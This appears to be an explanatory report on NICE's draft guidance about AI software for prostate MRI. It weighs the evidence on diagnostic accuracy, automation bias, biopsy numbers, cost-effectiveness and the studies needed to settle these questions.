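In a prospective study at two centres, Lee and colleagues found that 58% of the areas radiologists flagged with the software's help were cancer, compared with 48% of those they flagged alone. But sensitivity was 80% with the software and 93% without it. Radiologists could get a similar trade-off without software by using a stricter cut-off for flagging an area, so this is not clear evidence that the software helps them read scans better.

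### DeepHealth's advertised figures

DeepHealth advertises that radiologists using its software found 27% more suspicious areas, with sensitivity rising from 0.48 to 0.61, meaning they found 61 of every 100 tumours instead of 48. The figures come from the company's US clearance study of 12 radiologists and 250 scans, which it lists only as "data on file".

The sensitivity of 0.48 cannot be compared directly with the 94% in the PI-CAI study, because DeepHealth counted individual tumours, whereas the PI-CAI researchers counted patients. A radiologist who finds one of a man's two tumours scores 50% by the first method and 100% by the second. DeepHealth may also have used difficult scans. The company does not say how many more false alarms, if any, the radiologists raised when they found the extra tumours, so it is unclear whether they became more accurate or just flagged more areas.

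The company also advertises that inexperienced radiologists' sensitivity was more than 20% better with AI, citing a 2022 paper by Faiella and colleagues in *Tomography*. The paper's title calls it a "single-center preliminary study" of Quantib Prostate, the older version of the product, so it is weak evidence for the software DeepHealth sells now.

Another study appeared at the Radiological Society of North America's conference in late 2026. Yesil (2026), in *Prostate AI Boosts Cancer Detection by 16%*, reports that 12 radiologists read 247 scans. Their sensitivity rose by an average of 15.8% with AI, and all 12 improved, with gains ranging from 4.6% to 33.6%. The design closely resembles that of DeepHealth's study, but Yesil does not name the software, so the result cannot be credited to any of the seven products.

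Pi, ProstatID and QP-Prostate need their own reader studies. AI-Rad Companion does too, because radiologists may respond to it differently than to another Siemens product with a different display.

### Do less experienced radiologists gain more?

The committee's hope that AI will help most where specialists are lacking is plausible, because a specialist already finds most of what the software could point out. The studies generally support it:

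| Study | Software | Less experienced readers | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twilt and colleagues | PI-CAI research system | AUC rose by 0.053 | AUC rose by 0.018 |
| Sun and colleagues, 2025 | Research software | AUC rose from 0.84 to 0.89 | No meaningful gain |
| Labus and colleagues | Siemens syngo.via | More reliable results, both when flagging and when clearing | Little change |
| Ponsiglione and colleagues | Siemens syngo.via | Trainees' AUC rose from 0.81 to 0.83 (not significant) | AUC fell from 0.90 to 0.89 (not significant) |

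In the PI-CAI study, an expert was someone who had read more than 1,000 prostate scans and read over 200 a year. An NHS consultant who reads three a week, about 150 a year, would count as a non-expert however long they had been doing it. The non-experts are therefore a reasonable stand-in for general radiologists in smaller hospitals, although some were still in training.

Non-experts using AI had a higher AUC than experts without it and found more of the cancers, but they still raised more false alarms. Twilt and colleagues suggest that the non-experts accepted the software's findings but often kept their own mistaken ones too, because they feared missing a cancer. A small hospital that bought such software might catch as many cancers as a specialist centre but still send more men for unneeded biopsies.

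The trainees in Ponsiglione's study may have had less to gain from AI than most beginners, because they worked at a specialist cancer centre and saw more prostate cancer than trainees elsewhere would.

AI might also help less experienced radiologists read scans without contrast images. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Biparametric MRI for Detecting Prostate Cancer* compared shorter scans read with AI against full scans read without it. Among readers with low or medium experience, the AUC was 0.06 higher with the shorter scan and AI. But the study had only three radiologists and 105 men, and the confidence interval ran from −0.03 to 0.14, so the true difference could be zero.

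### Do radiologists agree more with AI?

The committee also hoped AI would make radiologists' readings more consistent, and results for Siemens' software conflict on this. Winkel and colleagues found that agreement between readers (kappa) rose from 0.22 to 0.36 with AI for scores of 4 or more. In Ponsiglione's study, overall kappa was 0.58 without AI and 0.57 with it.

Scores of 3, which mean a scan is inconclusive, are the most important test of whether AI helps. Ponsiglione's readers agreed on these scores little more than would be expected by chance, with a kappa of 0.19 without AI and 0.13 with it. The PI-CAI software also did not reduce the number of inconclusive scans. Readers were slightly more likely to choose a 3 when the software's own score was intermediate.

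Lee's study was more encouraging. Among patients whom radiologists had scored 3, the software raised specificity from 21% to 44% without reducing sensitivity. This suggests software can help to sort inconclusive scans, provided its result is clear and the radiologist is willing to act on it.

### Does AI save time?

The PI-CAI study did not measure efficiency, and radiologists could become more accurate without getting faster. The study therefore offers no evidence on whether the tools will ease the shortage of radiologists, as NICE hopes.

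Some smaller studies did find that AI saved time. *Clinical readiness of artificial intelligence in urology and andrology*, a review, describes one where AI cut reading time by 21% while the AUC rose from 0.84 to 0.88. This is probably Winkel's study, whose title mentions gains in accuracy and efficiency. In another study in the review, non-experts read each scan 58 seconds faster with software designed to explain its findings.

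Saving 58 seconds per scan would save about 19 minutes over 20 scans. That would be useful, but readers in a study may only have to mark and score suspicious areas, which is just part of a radiologist's work on a scan.

DeepHealth advertises a 37% reduction in "workflow time", but only for scans that lead to a recommendation for a biopsy. These scans need extra work, such as outlining the target for the needle, which software can partly automate. A clear scan needs none of this, so the saving across a whole list of patients would be smaller. The figure again comes from the company's own unpublished data.

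*Automated MRI system for clinically significant prostate cancer detection* tested ProAI, which is not among the seven products, with nine clinicians. They read scans faster with its help, and their accuracy rose from 0.80 to 0.86. Radiology workload was 32% lower when ProAI was then used in routine practice for 1,978 consecutive scans. The size of any reduction in the NHS would depend on how a hospital organised its reading and how much of the report the software wrote.

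NHS departments reported few such savings in the Royal College of Radiologists' census, though it covered every kind of scan.

Radiologists could save much more time if they did not have to read every scan. *Evaluating an AI-driven triaging workflow for MRI-based clinically significant prostate cancer diagnosis* (Twilt, Saha and colleagues, 2026) simulated a system in which AI diagnosed some patients itself and left the rest to radiologists. The AI handled 195 of the 400 scans, with a sensitivity and specificity of 94.7% on those. Under NICE's draft, radiologists must still read every scan, so AI can only save time by making each reading faster.

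### What happens when the software is wrong?

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's advice even when there is good reason to doubt it. Experiments on other kinds of scan suggest that radiologists often miss mistakes made by software, so these mistakes may make readings less accurate, not just slower.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes the clearest experiment, which used mammograms. Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggested scores that supposedly came from a new AI product. The scores were on BI-RADS, the breast equivalent of PI-RADS. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but the researchers deliberately gave incorrect scores for 12 of the next 40 mammograms.

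| Radiologists' experience | Mammograms rated correctly when the suggestion was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

More experienced radiologists did better, but even the very experienced ones got more than half of these mammograms wrong. The radiologists who gain most from good AI advice may also be the most easily misled by bad advice, which is a problem for the committee's hope that AI will help places without specialists.

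The figures don't predict how often prostate software would mislead radiologists, because the product was imaginary and the readers had little time to learn its weaknesses. Prostate software also marks areas as suspicious, which the radiologist can then check. But it doesn't mark tumours it has missed, so those errors may be just as hard to notice.

Warning clinicians that AI can be wrong may not be enough. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes a chest X-ray study in which clinicians followed wrong advice even after being told the system was unreliable. It also describes a study in which AI improved pathologists' overall performance but caused them to make errors on hard cases. An average improvement in a reader study can therefore hide new mistakes.

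The evidence on prostate MRI is more limited. Ponsiglione's study recorded how readers changed their scores after seeing the software's results, but did not deliberately give them wrong advice. Readers lowered the score of a suspicious scan 15 times, and in five of those cases the patient had significant cancer. In one, a trainee lowered a suspicious area's score from 3 to 2, and the biopsy found a Grade Group 3 cancer.

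The readers also raised a score of 2 eight times, but only one of those patients had significant cancer. Ponsiglione and colleagues think this may be a sign of automation bias. Overall, the 23 changes resulted in four fewer cancers detected and three fewer false alarms. These numbers are very small, and some readers may have changed their minds simply because they looked again.

Radiologists can also make the opposite mistake and reject good advice from AI. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement by five radiology societies, calls this algorithmic aversion. It may be one reason the PI-CAI readers did worse than the software that was helping them. Urging radiologists to be more sceptical could reduce automation bias but increase algorithmic aversion.

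Twilt and colleagues suggest giving readers more training in what the software's scores mean and how much weight to give them. The readers in their study had practised on only six scans. Radiologists could also record their own score before seeing the software's results, as Pi's "secondary read" seems to allow. This protects their independent judgement but adds a step, so any time saved would have to come from writing the report or preparing for the biopsy.

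*AI or Radiologist Interpretation for Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* describes a planned trial of 500 men in which a radiologist and AI software will each report on the scan without seeing the other's result. The radiologist will then write a merged report. Doctors will biopsy suspicious areas that either found, although the radiologist can overrule the software for safety. The biopsies should show which was right when they disagreed.

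## Would AI mean fewer biopsies, earlier diagnosis and value for money?

NICE chose to assess the software partly because inaccurate scan readings can lead to unnecessary biopsies, repeat scans and delayed diagnosis. But a more accurate reading helps a patient only if his doctor acts on it, the hospital finds him a biopsy appointment, the needle hits the tumour, the laboratory examines the samples and any treatment does him more good than harm.

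### A thousand men

The figures in this example are illustrative. Suppose 1,000 men have a scan and 350 of them have significant cancer. Suppose also that every man whose scan looks suspicious has a biopsy, and that the biopsy always finds a significant cancer if there is one. The table compares radiologists working alone with two ways software might change their results.

| | Sensitivity / specificity | Significant cancers found | Missed | Biopsies in men without significant cancer | All biopsies |
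|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists alone | 90% / 60% | 315 | 35 | 260 | 575 |
| With AI, fewer false alarms | 92% / 70% | 322 | 28 | 195 | 517 |
| With AI, more false alarms | 94% / 54% | 329 | 21 | 299 | 628 |

Radiologists find more cancers with either kind of help, but the hospital does 58 fewer biopsies with one and 53 more with the other. Specificity affects the number of biopsies more than sensitivity does because most of the men do not have significant cancer. Each percentage point added to specificity prevents 6.5 biopsies, and each point added to sensitivity leads to 3.5 more. A tool that raised sensitivity by two points would therefore need to raise specificity by about one point to keep the number of biopsies the same.

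The large PI-CAI reader study found improvements in both. If the same 1,000 men had scans read as accurately as in that study, AI would help radiologists find about nine more significant cancers, a worthwhile gain, but would reduce biopsies by only 2%, from 676 to 663.

### Acting on an uncertain scan

In practice, doctors do not offer a biopsy to every man with a score of 3. If the 71-year-old man's scan scores 3 and his PSA density is 0.14, just under the usual threshold, his doctor may already advise against one. Nothing would then change if the software led the radiologist to lower the score to 2, but if it led the radiologist to raise the score to 4, the man would probably be sent for a biopsy.

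Diagnostic Imaging's *Can AI Improve Clarity for PI-RADS 3 Assessments on Prostate MRI?* (2026) summarises an interview with Francesco Giganti, first author of the study of Pi at six NHS hospitals, about findings that AI can upgrade or downgrade scores of 3 and reduce unnecessary biopsies. The review *Modern Imaging and the Future of Prostate Biopsy* describes supporting such decisions as AI's most immediate role.

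DeepHealth's study in *European Radiology*, which the company announced in October 2026, concerns these decisions and used scans taken in Germany, the Netherlands and the United States between 2014 and 2025. Imaging Technology News reported that combining the software's assessment with the radiologist's could reduce biopsies by 18.9%, with a sensitivity of 98.4%. Of the 787 men, 380 had significant cancer, so that sensitivity means finding 374 of them and missing six.

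If all 787 men would otherwise have had a biopsy, the combination would have avoided about 149. Six of those would have been in men with significant cancer and 143 in men without it, so roughly 24 men would have been spared a biopsy for each significant cancer missed. But in the NHS, men with a clear scan usually avoid a biopsy already, so a hospital could not expect to save that many. The study was also retrospective, so it shows which biopsies doctors might have skipped but can't confirm that they would have done so. DeepHealth sells the software, and an independent test in British hospitals would be more persuasive.

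British evidence supports a similar use of Pi. In *AI decision support for increasing prostate biopsy efficiency*, Sushentsev, Arya and colleagues (2026) combined the radiologist's PI-RADS score, an automatically calculated PSA density and the software's risk score. They developed the system on 770 cases, then tested it on 252 men from six UK centres and compared its advice with what doctors had done. They found that following its advice would have avoided 28 biopsies and missed one significant cancer.

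These are probably the same 252 patients as in Giganti's study. If so, 137 had a biopsy, and the system would have avoided about a fifth of those biopsies. The system missed one cancer, which is too few to establish how safe it is, because it could easily have missed three or four in another group of the same size. Lucida Medical employees again co-wrote the paper.

Lee's South Korean study of Siemens' software had a less favourable result. Carey reported that the team saw the software as a way to tailor biopsy recommendations when the radiologist is unsure. Using the software's result for inconclusive scans would have correctly cleared 25 more of the 108 men without significant cancer, but missed three more of the 97 men who had it. The extra misses could be due to chance, but at face value about eight more men would be cleared for each extra cancer missed, a much worse ratio than in the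 studies of DeepHealth's software and Pi.

Hospitals also have other ways to avoid biopsies. *Targeted biopsy with or without systematic biopsy in PI-RADS-stratified prostate biopsy* describes a model that combined a man's age, his prostate volume, the Stockholm3 blood test and the size of the suspicious area on MRI, and could reduce biopsies by 33% while keeping 98% sensitivity. The data came from a screening trial, so the figure is not directly comparable with DeepHealth's 18.9%. But it suggests that a fair test would compare AI with doctors who already make good use of PSA density and blood tests. In the study of Pi, some of the reduction in biopsies may have come from PSA density, which a doctor can calculate without AI.

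### Faster reports and earlier diagnosis

AI could get a man his result sooner, depending on what he is waiting for. Suppose a hospital scans 100 men a week, with the same mix of patients as in the example, and can do 55 biopsies. Radiologists working without AI would request 57 or 58, so the biopsy queue would grow by two or three men a week. If AI made the reports faster but no more accurate, men would simply join that queue sooner.

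Fewer false alarms would help more. At 92% sensitivity and 70% specificity, the hospital would need to do about 52 biopsies a week and could start to clear the queue. At 94% sensitivity and 54% specificity, it would need to do about 63, and the queue would grow by eight men a week. Some men with dangerous cancers might then wait longer for a diagnosis, even though radiologists were spotting more of those cancers on the scans.

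Fewer biopsies would also reduce the laboratory's work. A biopsy through the skin behind the scrotum samples six to eight sites, according to NICE, and doctors may take up to four more samples from an area that looked suspicious on the scan. Counting only the six to eight sites, 58 fewer biopsies would mean roughly 350 to 460 fewer samples. NICE is separately assessing AI that helps pathologists examine prostate biopsies. That software requires digital pathology, as McCool and colleagues note, so a laboratory that examines only glass slides under a microscope could not use it.

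Men without cancer could benefit more directly, because a clear report often ends their wait. In the example with fewer false alarms, 65 more men would get the all-clear after the scan instead of after a biopsy. But moving suspicious scans to the front of the queue could delay the all-clear for men whose scans look normal.

There is little direct evidence on waiting times. Twilt, Saha and colleagues (2026) found that sorting scans with AI made diagnosis more efficient, but in a simulation of a hospital's work. The NHS pilot of Pi could provide actual waiting times.

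"Earlier diagnosis" can also mean finding a cancer before it spreads, which is harder for this software to do. A Pharmaceutical Technology article on the pilot includes a forecast from the data company GlobalData that 15% of men diagnosed in 2033 will have stage 4 cancer, the most advanced stage, and a suggestion that using Pi across the country would lower that share. The effect would probably be small. The software reads scans of men whom a GP has already referred, so it cannot help a man who sees his GP after the cancer has spread, and NICE assessed it only for cancers that seem confined to the prostate. It could prevent a late diagnosis if a radiologist would otherwise have missed the tumour and it would not have been found in time another way, such as by following up a rising PSA.

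### Would AI find more harmless cancers?

If software prompts radiologists to flag more areas, more men will have biopsies and overdiagnosis may increase. This is the main objection to judging the tools by how many cancers they find.

The counterargument is that better specificity would reduce overdiagnosis, because fewer men without significant cancer would have a biopsy. The example supports either argument, depending on the specificity assumed. If a quarter of the men who had an unneeded biopsy had a Grade Group 1 cancer, reading by radiologists alone would lead to 65 such diagnoses. That number would fall to about 49 with 70% specificity and rise to about 75 with 54%.

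That calculation assumes that the men whom AI spares a biopsy are as likely as the others to have a Grade Group 1 cancer, which may be wrong. In the PI-CAI reader study, specificity improved but readers flagged just as many insignificant cancers. The software had helped them to dismiss false alarms in men with no cancer. Those men would avoid a biopsy, but overdiagnosis would not fall.

*Diagnostic performance of bpMRI versus mpMRI and AI-assisted bpMRI* reports a more encouraging result for shorter scans without contrast. Across all readers, biopsies would have found 4.6 significant cancers for each Grade Group 1 cancer with AI, compared with 3.9 without it. Among less experienced readers, the ratio rose from 3.4 to 4.1, and their decisions would also have led to fewer unproductive biopsies. But they ruled men out less safely with AI, and the experts missed one or two more significant cancers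 with it. In the Siemens reader study by Ponsiglione and colleagues, experts' ratio improved only slightly.

So the reply is sound in principle, but a hospital cannot assume that its software will reduce overdiagnosis. The result depends partly on the cut-off and on the radiologist's willingness to dismiss the software's marks. Much of the harm from overdiagnosis also depends on whether a man with a Grade Group 1 cancer has an operation or goes on active surveillance.

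Some Grade Group 2 cancers might never cause harm either, yet every study that uses the standard threshold counts finding one as a success. The gain in sensitivity will benefit patients less than it appears to if the extra cancers that AI finds are mostly small and slow-growing, but it could benefit them much more if those cancers are aggressive. Studies should report the grades of the extra cancers as well as their number.

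### How NICE judges value for money

NICE measures health benefits in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs). One QALY is a year in full health. If illness reduces a person's quality of life to 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, a year counts as 0.8 QALYs. The measure can therefore combine the benefit of living longer with harms such as incontinence after surgery.

Economists add up the extra costs of a new technology, subtract any savings and divide the result by the QALYs gained. For many years NICE generally regarded anything below £20,000 to £30,000 per QALY as good value. It counts costs to the NHS and to publicly funded social care, but not a patient's travel or lost earnings.

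The calculation below applies this method to the 1,000 men. All the prices and health effects are invented. The software costs £40 per scan, and a biopsy costs £600 including laboratory work. Each extra significant cancer found gains 0.1 QALYs, and each extra Grade Group 1 diagnosis loses 0.05. The calculation leaves out treatment costs.

| | AI with fewer false alarms | AI with more false alarms |
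|---|---|---|
| Cost of software | £40,000 | £40,000 |
| Change in the cost of biopsies | −£34,800 | +£31,800 |
| Net cost | £5,200 | £71,800 |
| QALYs gained from extra cancers found | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| Cost per QALY, ignoring overdiagnosis | £7,400 | £51,300 |
| Cost per QALY, including overdiagnosis | £3,500 | £79,800 |

The tool that finds more cancers is much worse value for money here. Overdiagnosis also makes a large difference, but the York Health Economics Consortium's protocol, published by NICE, lists the detection and treatment of insignificant cancer among the effects that its model may not be able to quantify. The consortium would discuss any such effect in words instead. The committee could therefore have a cost per QALY that leaves out one of the main possible harms, and would have to use its judgement to allow for that.

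### The York group's model

The York group planned to model the first year and the rest of the patient's life separately. The first part is a decision tree that follows men through each possible scan result and counts correct diagnoses, mistakes and repeat scans. It also values the staff time saved and any improvement in quality of life from a faster diagnosis. The second part estimates how many men are alive at each later date and how many of those have cancer that has progressed, then calculates their costs and QALYs.

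Costs and benefits count for 3.5% less for each year before they occur, so a QALY gained ten years from now is worth about 0.71 of one gained today. This matters for prostate cancer because the NHS pays for the software and biopsies immediately, while a man whose cancer might have killed him in 15 years gains most of his benefit much later.

There are few data on those later years, so the group expected to rely partly on experts and exploratory assumptions. It planned to vary the inputs to see which changed the result most, and possibly to model experienced and inexperienced radiologists separately. NICE's earlier *Health economic model report*, written for an update of its prostate cancer guideline, reported little certainty about the long-term follow-up of men with apparently negative findings. These include men whose cancer the radiologist missed, and the York model has to estimate what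 happens to them.

Economists can also disagree about a finished model. The York group (YHEC) raised several concerns about the one that the UK National Screening Committee used for its decision on prostate screening. For this critique, published by the charity Prostate Cancer Research, YHEC (2026) reviewed the model's methods and data, held workshops with clinicians and put questions to the Sheffield researchers who built it. The dispute was about screening, but a model of AI tools will also have to make assumptions about how prostate cancers grow and how much treatment helps.

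The protocol dates from March 2026, before the modelling was done, and contains no prices or results. It is not yet known whether the tools are good value. The committee's draft recommendation implies only that it considered this plausible for five of them.

NICE faced similar uncertainty when it assessed fusion biopsy systems, another type of prostate software. It found that their value depended on how many more high-grade cancers they detected. NICE concluded that the systems could be cost-effective, but that the estimates were uncertain because the studies had found few such cancers. The same problem arises when an AI tool finds a handful of extra cancers in a study of a few hundred men.

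How a company charges could matter as much as the headline price. The York group planned to examine one-off purchases, annual subscriptions, site licences and payment per scan. If a site licence cost £30,000 a year (another invented figure), a hospital doing 1,500 prostate scans a year would pay £20 per scan, while one doing 500 would pay £60. Small hospitals, where the committee hopes AI will help most, might therefore get the worst deal unless they paid per scan or shared a licence.

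The hospital also has to pay for data storage, staff training and the connection to its PACS. It would lose some of this money if NICE later decided the software was not worth using. The York group planned to estimate that loss, including the upfront cost of the software, staff time spent on training and the cost of removing the system.

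## What evidence must be gathered in two years, and can it settle the question?

NICE published a draft evidence generation plan with its draft guidance and invited comments on both. Two years is probably long enough to learn whether the software reduces biopsies or shortens waits, if the companies set up fair comparisons. It is too short to count all the cancers that radiologists miss, and much too short to show whether the software helps men live longer.

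### What the companies have to show

The companies must show that all five recommended products are accurate in real-world settings, as pharmaphorum reported. They must also measure the products' effects on the number of biopsies, waiting times for biopsy and diagnosis, radiologists' capacity and workflow, and patient outcomes.

These headings are broad, so the table matches them with more specific outcomes from the scope NICE published in March, and with records that could supply the figures.

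| What the companies must measure | Related outcomes in the scope | Records that could help |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Significant cancers found and missed; insignificant cancers found; grade at diagnosis | Scan reports, biopsy results, later cancer registrations |
| Biopsies | People who have one; number of samples taken | Laboratory records |
| Waits | Time to an all-clear, a diagnosis or the start of treatment | Hospitals' cancer waiting-time data |
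| Capacity and workflow | Reading time; time until the report is ready; repeat scans; software failures | Time stamps in the radiology system |
| Patient outcomes | Complications, quality of life, survival | Hospital records, questionnaires, death registrations |

Routine records show when a radiologist finished a report, but not how many minutes they spent on it or what they thought before they saw the software's marks. A hospital would have to ask its radiologists to record a score before they see the marks, which adds work. It should also count the scans that the software could not process.

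NICE's plan for software that detects fractures on X-rays outlines the missing evidence and the data needed, but leaves the companies to write the study protocols. It covers the four products that hospitals may use and omits a fifth that NICE restricted to research. If the prostate plan follows the same pattern, it will omit hProstate and mdprostate, and their makers, hevi AI and mediaire, will have to work out for themselves which studies would change the committee's mind.

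A company that does not get the data collected could lose its recommendation. NICE's plan for AI that detects bowel polyps includes a check at six months, when NICE wants companies to have agreements in place to generate the evidence. NICE also asks them to report any problem as soon as possible. If a company with a prostate tool took the full six months to sign up hospitals and needed three months at the end for analysis, it would have only 15 months of the two years to collect scans.

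### How many men would a study need?

Suppose a company wants to know how sensitive radiologists are when they use its software. If the answer is near 90%, and the company wants a 95% confidence interval of 3 percentage points either way, the number of men with significant cancer it needs is:

1.96² × 0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 0.03² = 384

Sensitivity is measured only in men who have significant cancer, so if 35% of the men scanned have it, the study needs about 1,100 men in all. A hospital that does 1,500 prostate scans a year could reach that number in about nine months.

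This would describe radiologists who use the software without showing whether they do better than radiologists who don't. That takes two groups of men, and the size of each depends on how big a difference the researchers hope to find. To detect a fall in the share of men having a biopsy from 50% to 45%, they need:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.45 × 0.55) ÷ 0.05² = 1,560 men per group

The 1.96 corresponds to the conventional 5% significance level, which means that if the software had no effect, a study would wrongly find one about one time in 20. The 0.84 corresponds to the conventional 80% power, which means that a study would detect a real fall of this size four times out of five.

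A few hospitals could manage two groups of 1,560 men. But the committee judges each product on its own evidence, so five products would need 15,600 men in total. A fall of five points may also be optimistic. In the previous section, applying the PI-CAI reader study's results to 1,000 men reduced biopsies only from 676 to 663, or 1.3 points. The table shows how quickly the number of men needed grows as the fall in biopsies gets smaller.

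| Change that the study should detect | Men needed in each group |
|---|---|
| Biopsies fall from 50% to 45% | 1,560 |
| Sensitivity rises from 90% to 92% | 9,200 |
| Biopsies fall from 67.6% to 66.3% | 20,500 |

The middle row assumes that 35% of the men have significant cancer and that the researchers know about every case. A small study that finds no effect on biopsies would not prove that there is none. It also could not establish how well a product works for a minority of patients, because that would require a large enough sample of those patients.

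### Missed cancers are hard to count

Most men with a clear scan never have a biopsy, so a hospital's own figures will overstate its radiologists' sensitivity. In the previous section's example, radiologists with 92% sensitivity found 322 of 350 significant cancers and missed 28. If a rising PSA led doctors to find seven of those 28 before the study ended, the hospital would know of 329 cancers and calculate a sensitivity of 98%, six percentage points too high.

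Longer follow-up reduces this error. But only men scanned on the first day of the two-year evidence-generation period could be followed for the two full years that the PI-RADS committee asks for. Hospitals that already use AI-Rad Companion, Pi or QP-Prostate could contribute data from patients scanned earlier, if they kept the software's results and know which version produced them.

In their study of Pi, Giganti and colleagues dealt with the problem by focusing on how the software compared with the radiologists, since missed cancers affect the absolute figures for both. A company could do something similar by counting how many significant cancers doctors find per 1,000 men scanned, with and without AI. Random assignment should give both groups about the same number of cancers, so if doctors find fewer in one group, they have probably missed more there.

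A trial of this kind could at least rule out serious harm. If doctors find significant cancer in 31.5% of men in both groups, about 1,350 men per group would be enough to exclude a fall in detection of more than five percentage points, the margin used in the trial of shorter scans. That margin is generous, because it would allow doctors to miss significant cancer in up to 50 of every 1,000 men scanned, or nearly one in six of those whose cancer they would otherwise find.

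### What can mislead a comparison?

The easiest study for a hospital is a before-and-after comparison, in which it records its biopsy rate for a year, installs the software and records the rate for another year. But the mix of patients may also change between the two years. Radiologists with 90% sensitivity and 60% specificity flag 57.5% of men if 35% have significant cancer. If an awareness campaign then brought in many more low-risk men, so that only 25% had significant cancer, the same radiologists would flag 52.5% without reading the scans any differently. The hospital could then wrongly credit the software with a fall of five percentage points in its biopsy rate.

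A new scanner or a newly hired specialist could distort the result in the same way. Experts also told NICE that people take time to learn to use these tools effectively, so results from the first few weeks may understate how well the software works. A company that updates its software halfway through will have a smaller sample for each version. Researchers can partly guard against these problems by plotting monthly results over a long period and checking whether the trend changes when hospitals start using the software.

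Comparing hospitals over the same months removes the effect of a national campaign, but a hospital that buys AI may also have more money, newer scanners or keener radiologists than one that doesn't. Comparing how much each hospital has changed is safer. If the share of men having a biopsy fell from 52% to 46% at a hospital with AI, and from 50% to 47% at one without it, the estimated effect of the software would be a fall of three percentage points, which is the first hospital's six-point fall minus the second's three-point fall. This estimate is valid only if the share would have changed by the same amount at both hospitals without AI.

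A randomised trial avoids that assumption. UCLA Health describes one in American breast screening, where a computer randomly assigns each mammogram to an AI group or a non-AI group. Radiologists read every mammogram and make the final decisions, but see the software's results only for the AI group. A hospital could do the same with prostate scans. The men in the two groups would, on average, have similar ages, PSA levels and cancers, and the staff and scanners would be the same.

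If a trial randomises individual scans, radiologists who read for both groups might learn from the software and apply what they learn to scans read without it, which would make the software's effect look smaller. This design also doesn't work for a tool that sorts the queue. When the software moves one man's scan forward, others wait longer, including men in the comparison group, so the gap between the groups exaggerates the benefit.

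To measure waiting times fairly, researchers would have to randomise whole hospitals, or randomise the weeks when the sorting is switched on. Randomising hospitals requires many more patients, because men at one hospital share its scanners, its radiologists and their habits. If each hospital contributed 150 men, and differences between hospitals accounted for 2% of the variation in biopsies, the trial would need about four times as many men (1 + 149 × 0.02). Each group would grow from 1,560 men to about 6,200, from more than 40 hospitals. If that is too many, all the hospitals could adopt the software on different dates, in random order. Each hospital would then provide results from before and after it started, and hospitals that had not yet started would provide a comparison without AI.

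### Why survival will not be known

NICE's scope includes survival and progression-free survival, the time a person lives without the cancer getting worse. Neither can show much in two years, because the assessment covers cancers that seem confined to the prostate, and very few of these are fatal within that time.

In the thousand-man example, raising sensitivity from 90% to 92% found seven more significant cancers. If one in five of those men would otherwise have died of the disease within 15 years, and treatment prevented all of those deaths, the software would prevent 1.4 deaths per 1,000 scans. Nearly all of those deaths would have occurred long after NICE had made its decision.

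Early survival figures could also mislead. A man who will die of prostate cancer at 80 whatever his doctors do survives for four years if they diagnose him at 76. If AI leads to a diagnosis at 74, he survives for six years and counts as a five-year survivor, although he still dies at 80. Epidemiologists call this lead-time bias.

Companies will therefore have to rely on results that appear sooner, such as the grade of the extra cancers, time to treatment, biopsy complications and men's quality of life. NICE would still need an economic model to estimate the effect on length of life from these results, and two more years of scans will not supply the long-term data that the York group expected not to have.

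### Studies already planned or under way

Some evidence may come from studies that researchers or the NHS planned before the draft appeared.

| Study | Product | Comparison | Size | Last reported status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PARADIGM | Pi | AI and a radiologist read every scan separately | 500 men | Due to start in October 2026 and finish in January 2029 |
| US trial | AI-Rad Companion Prostate MR | Radiologist alone, radiologist with AI, AI alone | No figure in NICE's scope | Recruiting in March 2026 |
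| NHS pilot | Pi | No comparison group reported | 10,000 scans at up to 15 hospitals | Due to start in Leeds in early 2026 |

The main aim of PARADIGM, a study led from University College London, is to test whether AI is no worse than radiologists at detecting significant cancer in men who have never had a biopsy. Men in the study have a biopsy if either the AI or the radiologist finds something suspicious. The researchers will also count insignificant cancers and analyse cost-effectiveness, and they may have a second AI program read the scans. The Health Research Authority's *PARADIGM* records that an ethics committee gave the study a favourable opinion on 30 April 2026.

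*Prostate MRI Analysis by Radiologists and Artificial Intelligence*, Tundra Space's copy of the PARADIGM trial's registry entry, identifies the main AI program as Pi. The funders listed in *AI or Radiologist Interpretation for Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* include the National Institute for Health and Care Research and the European Association of Urology's research foundation, but not Lucida Medical, which paid for the earlier study of Pi. PARADIGM would therefore be a useful check on that study.

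PARADIGM has 500 men, fewer than the thousands in the earlier calculations, but it can compare the AI with radiologists more precisely than a trial that split the same number of men into two groups. With 250 men in each group, and biopsies finding significant cancer in about 30% of each, the difference between the groups would be uncertain by eight percentage points either way. In PARADIGM, the AI and the radiologists both assess every man, so the difference depends only on the cancers that one finds and the other misses. If the radiologists found 15 cancers that the AI missed, and the AI found ten that the radiologists missed, the difference would be one percentage point, uncertain by about two either way.

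PARADIGM's main result concerns AI alone, so it will not directly answer NICE's question. The merged report, which the radiologist writes after seeing the AI's findings, is more relevant. Comparing it with the radiologist's first report should show how many extra significant cancers the software helps find, and how many extra biopsies it leads to in men without significant cancer. But the trial cannot show whether AI saves time, because each scan needs extra reports. Cancers that both the radiologist and the AI miss may also go undetected, because about 30% of the men are likely to have a clear scan and a low enough risk to go without a biopsy. The trial also checks each centre's MRI quality before the centre can take part, so results may be better than in an average hospital.

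The trial may also finish too late for NICE's reassessment. EMJ's *AI vs Radiologists in Prostate MRI Cancer Detection* reported that recruitment was expected to begin in the first quarter of 2026, when 45 centres in 14 countries were interested. By the time of the later abstract, 81 centres in 25 countries were interested, but the start had slipped to October. Tundra Space still listed the trial as not yet recruiting on 30 June. Recruitment should take 18 months, and the trial is due to finish in January 2029, about when NICE's two years are likely to end. Another delay of a few months could mean that NICE has to decide without the results or postpone its reassessment.

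The US trial of AI-Rad Companion is closer to the use that NICE assessed, because it compares radiologists who have the software with radiologists who don't. Its AI-only readings should also help to show whether radiologists follow the software when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. But the trial has only one centre, so a good result would not show that the software helps in an English district general hospital. NICE was looking for evidence from a range of settings relevant to the UK.

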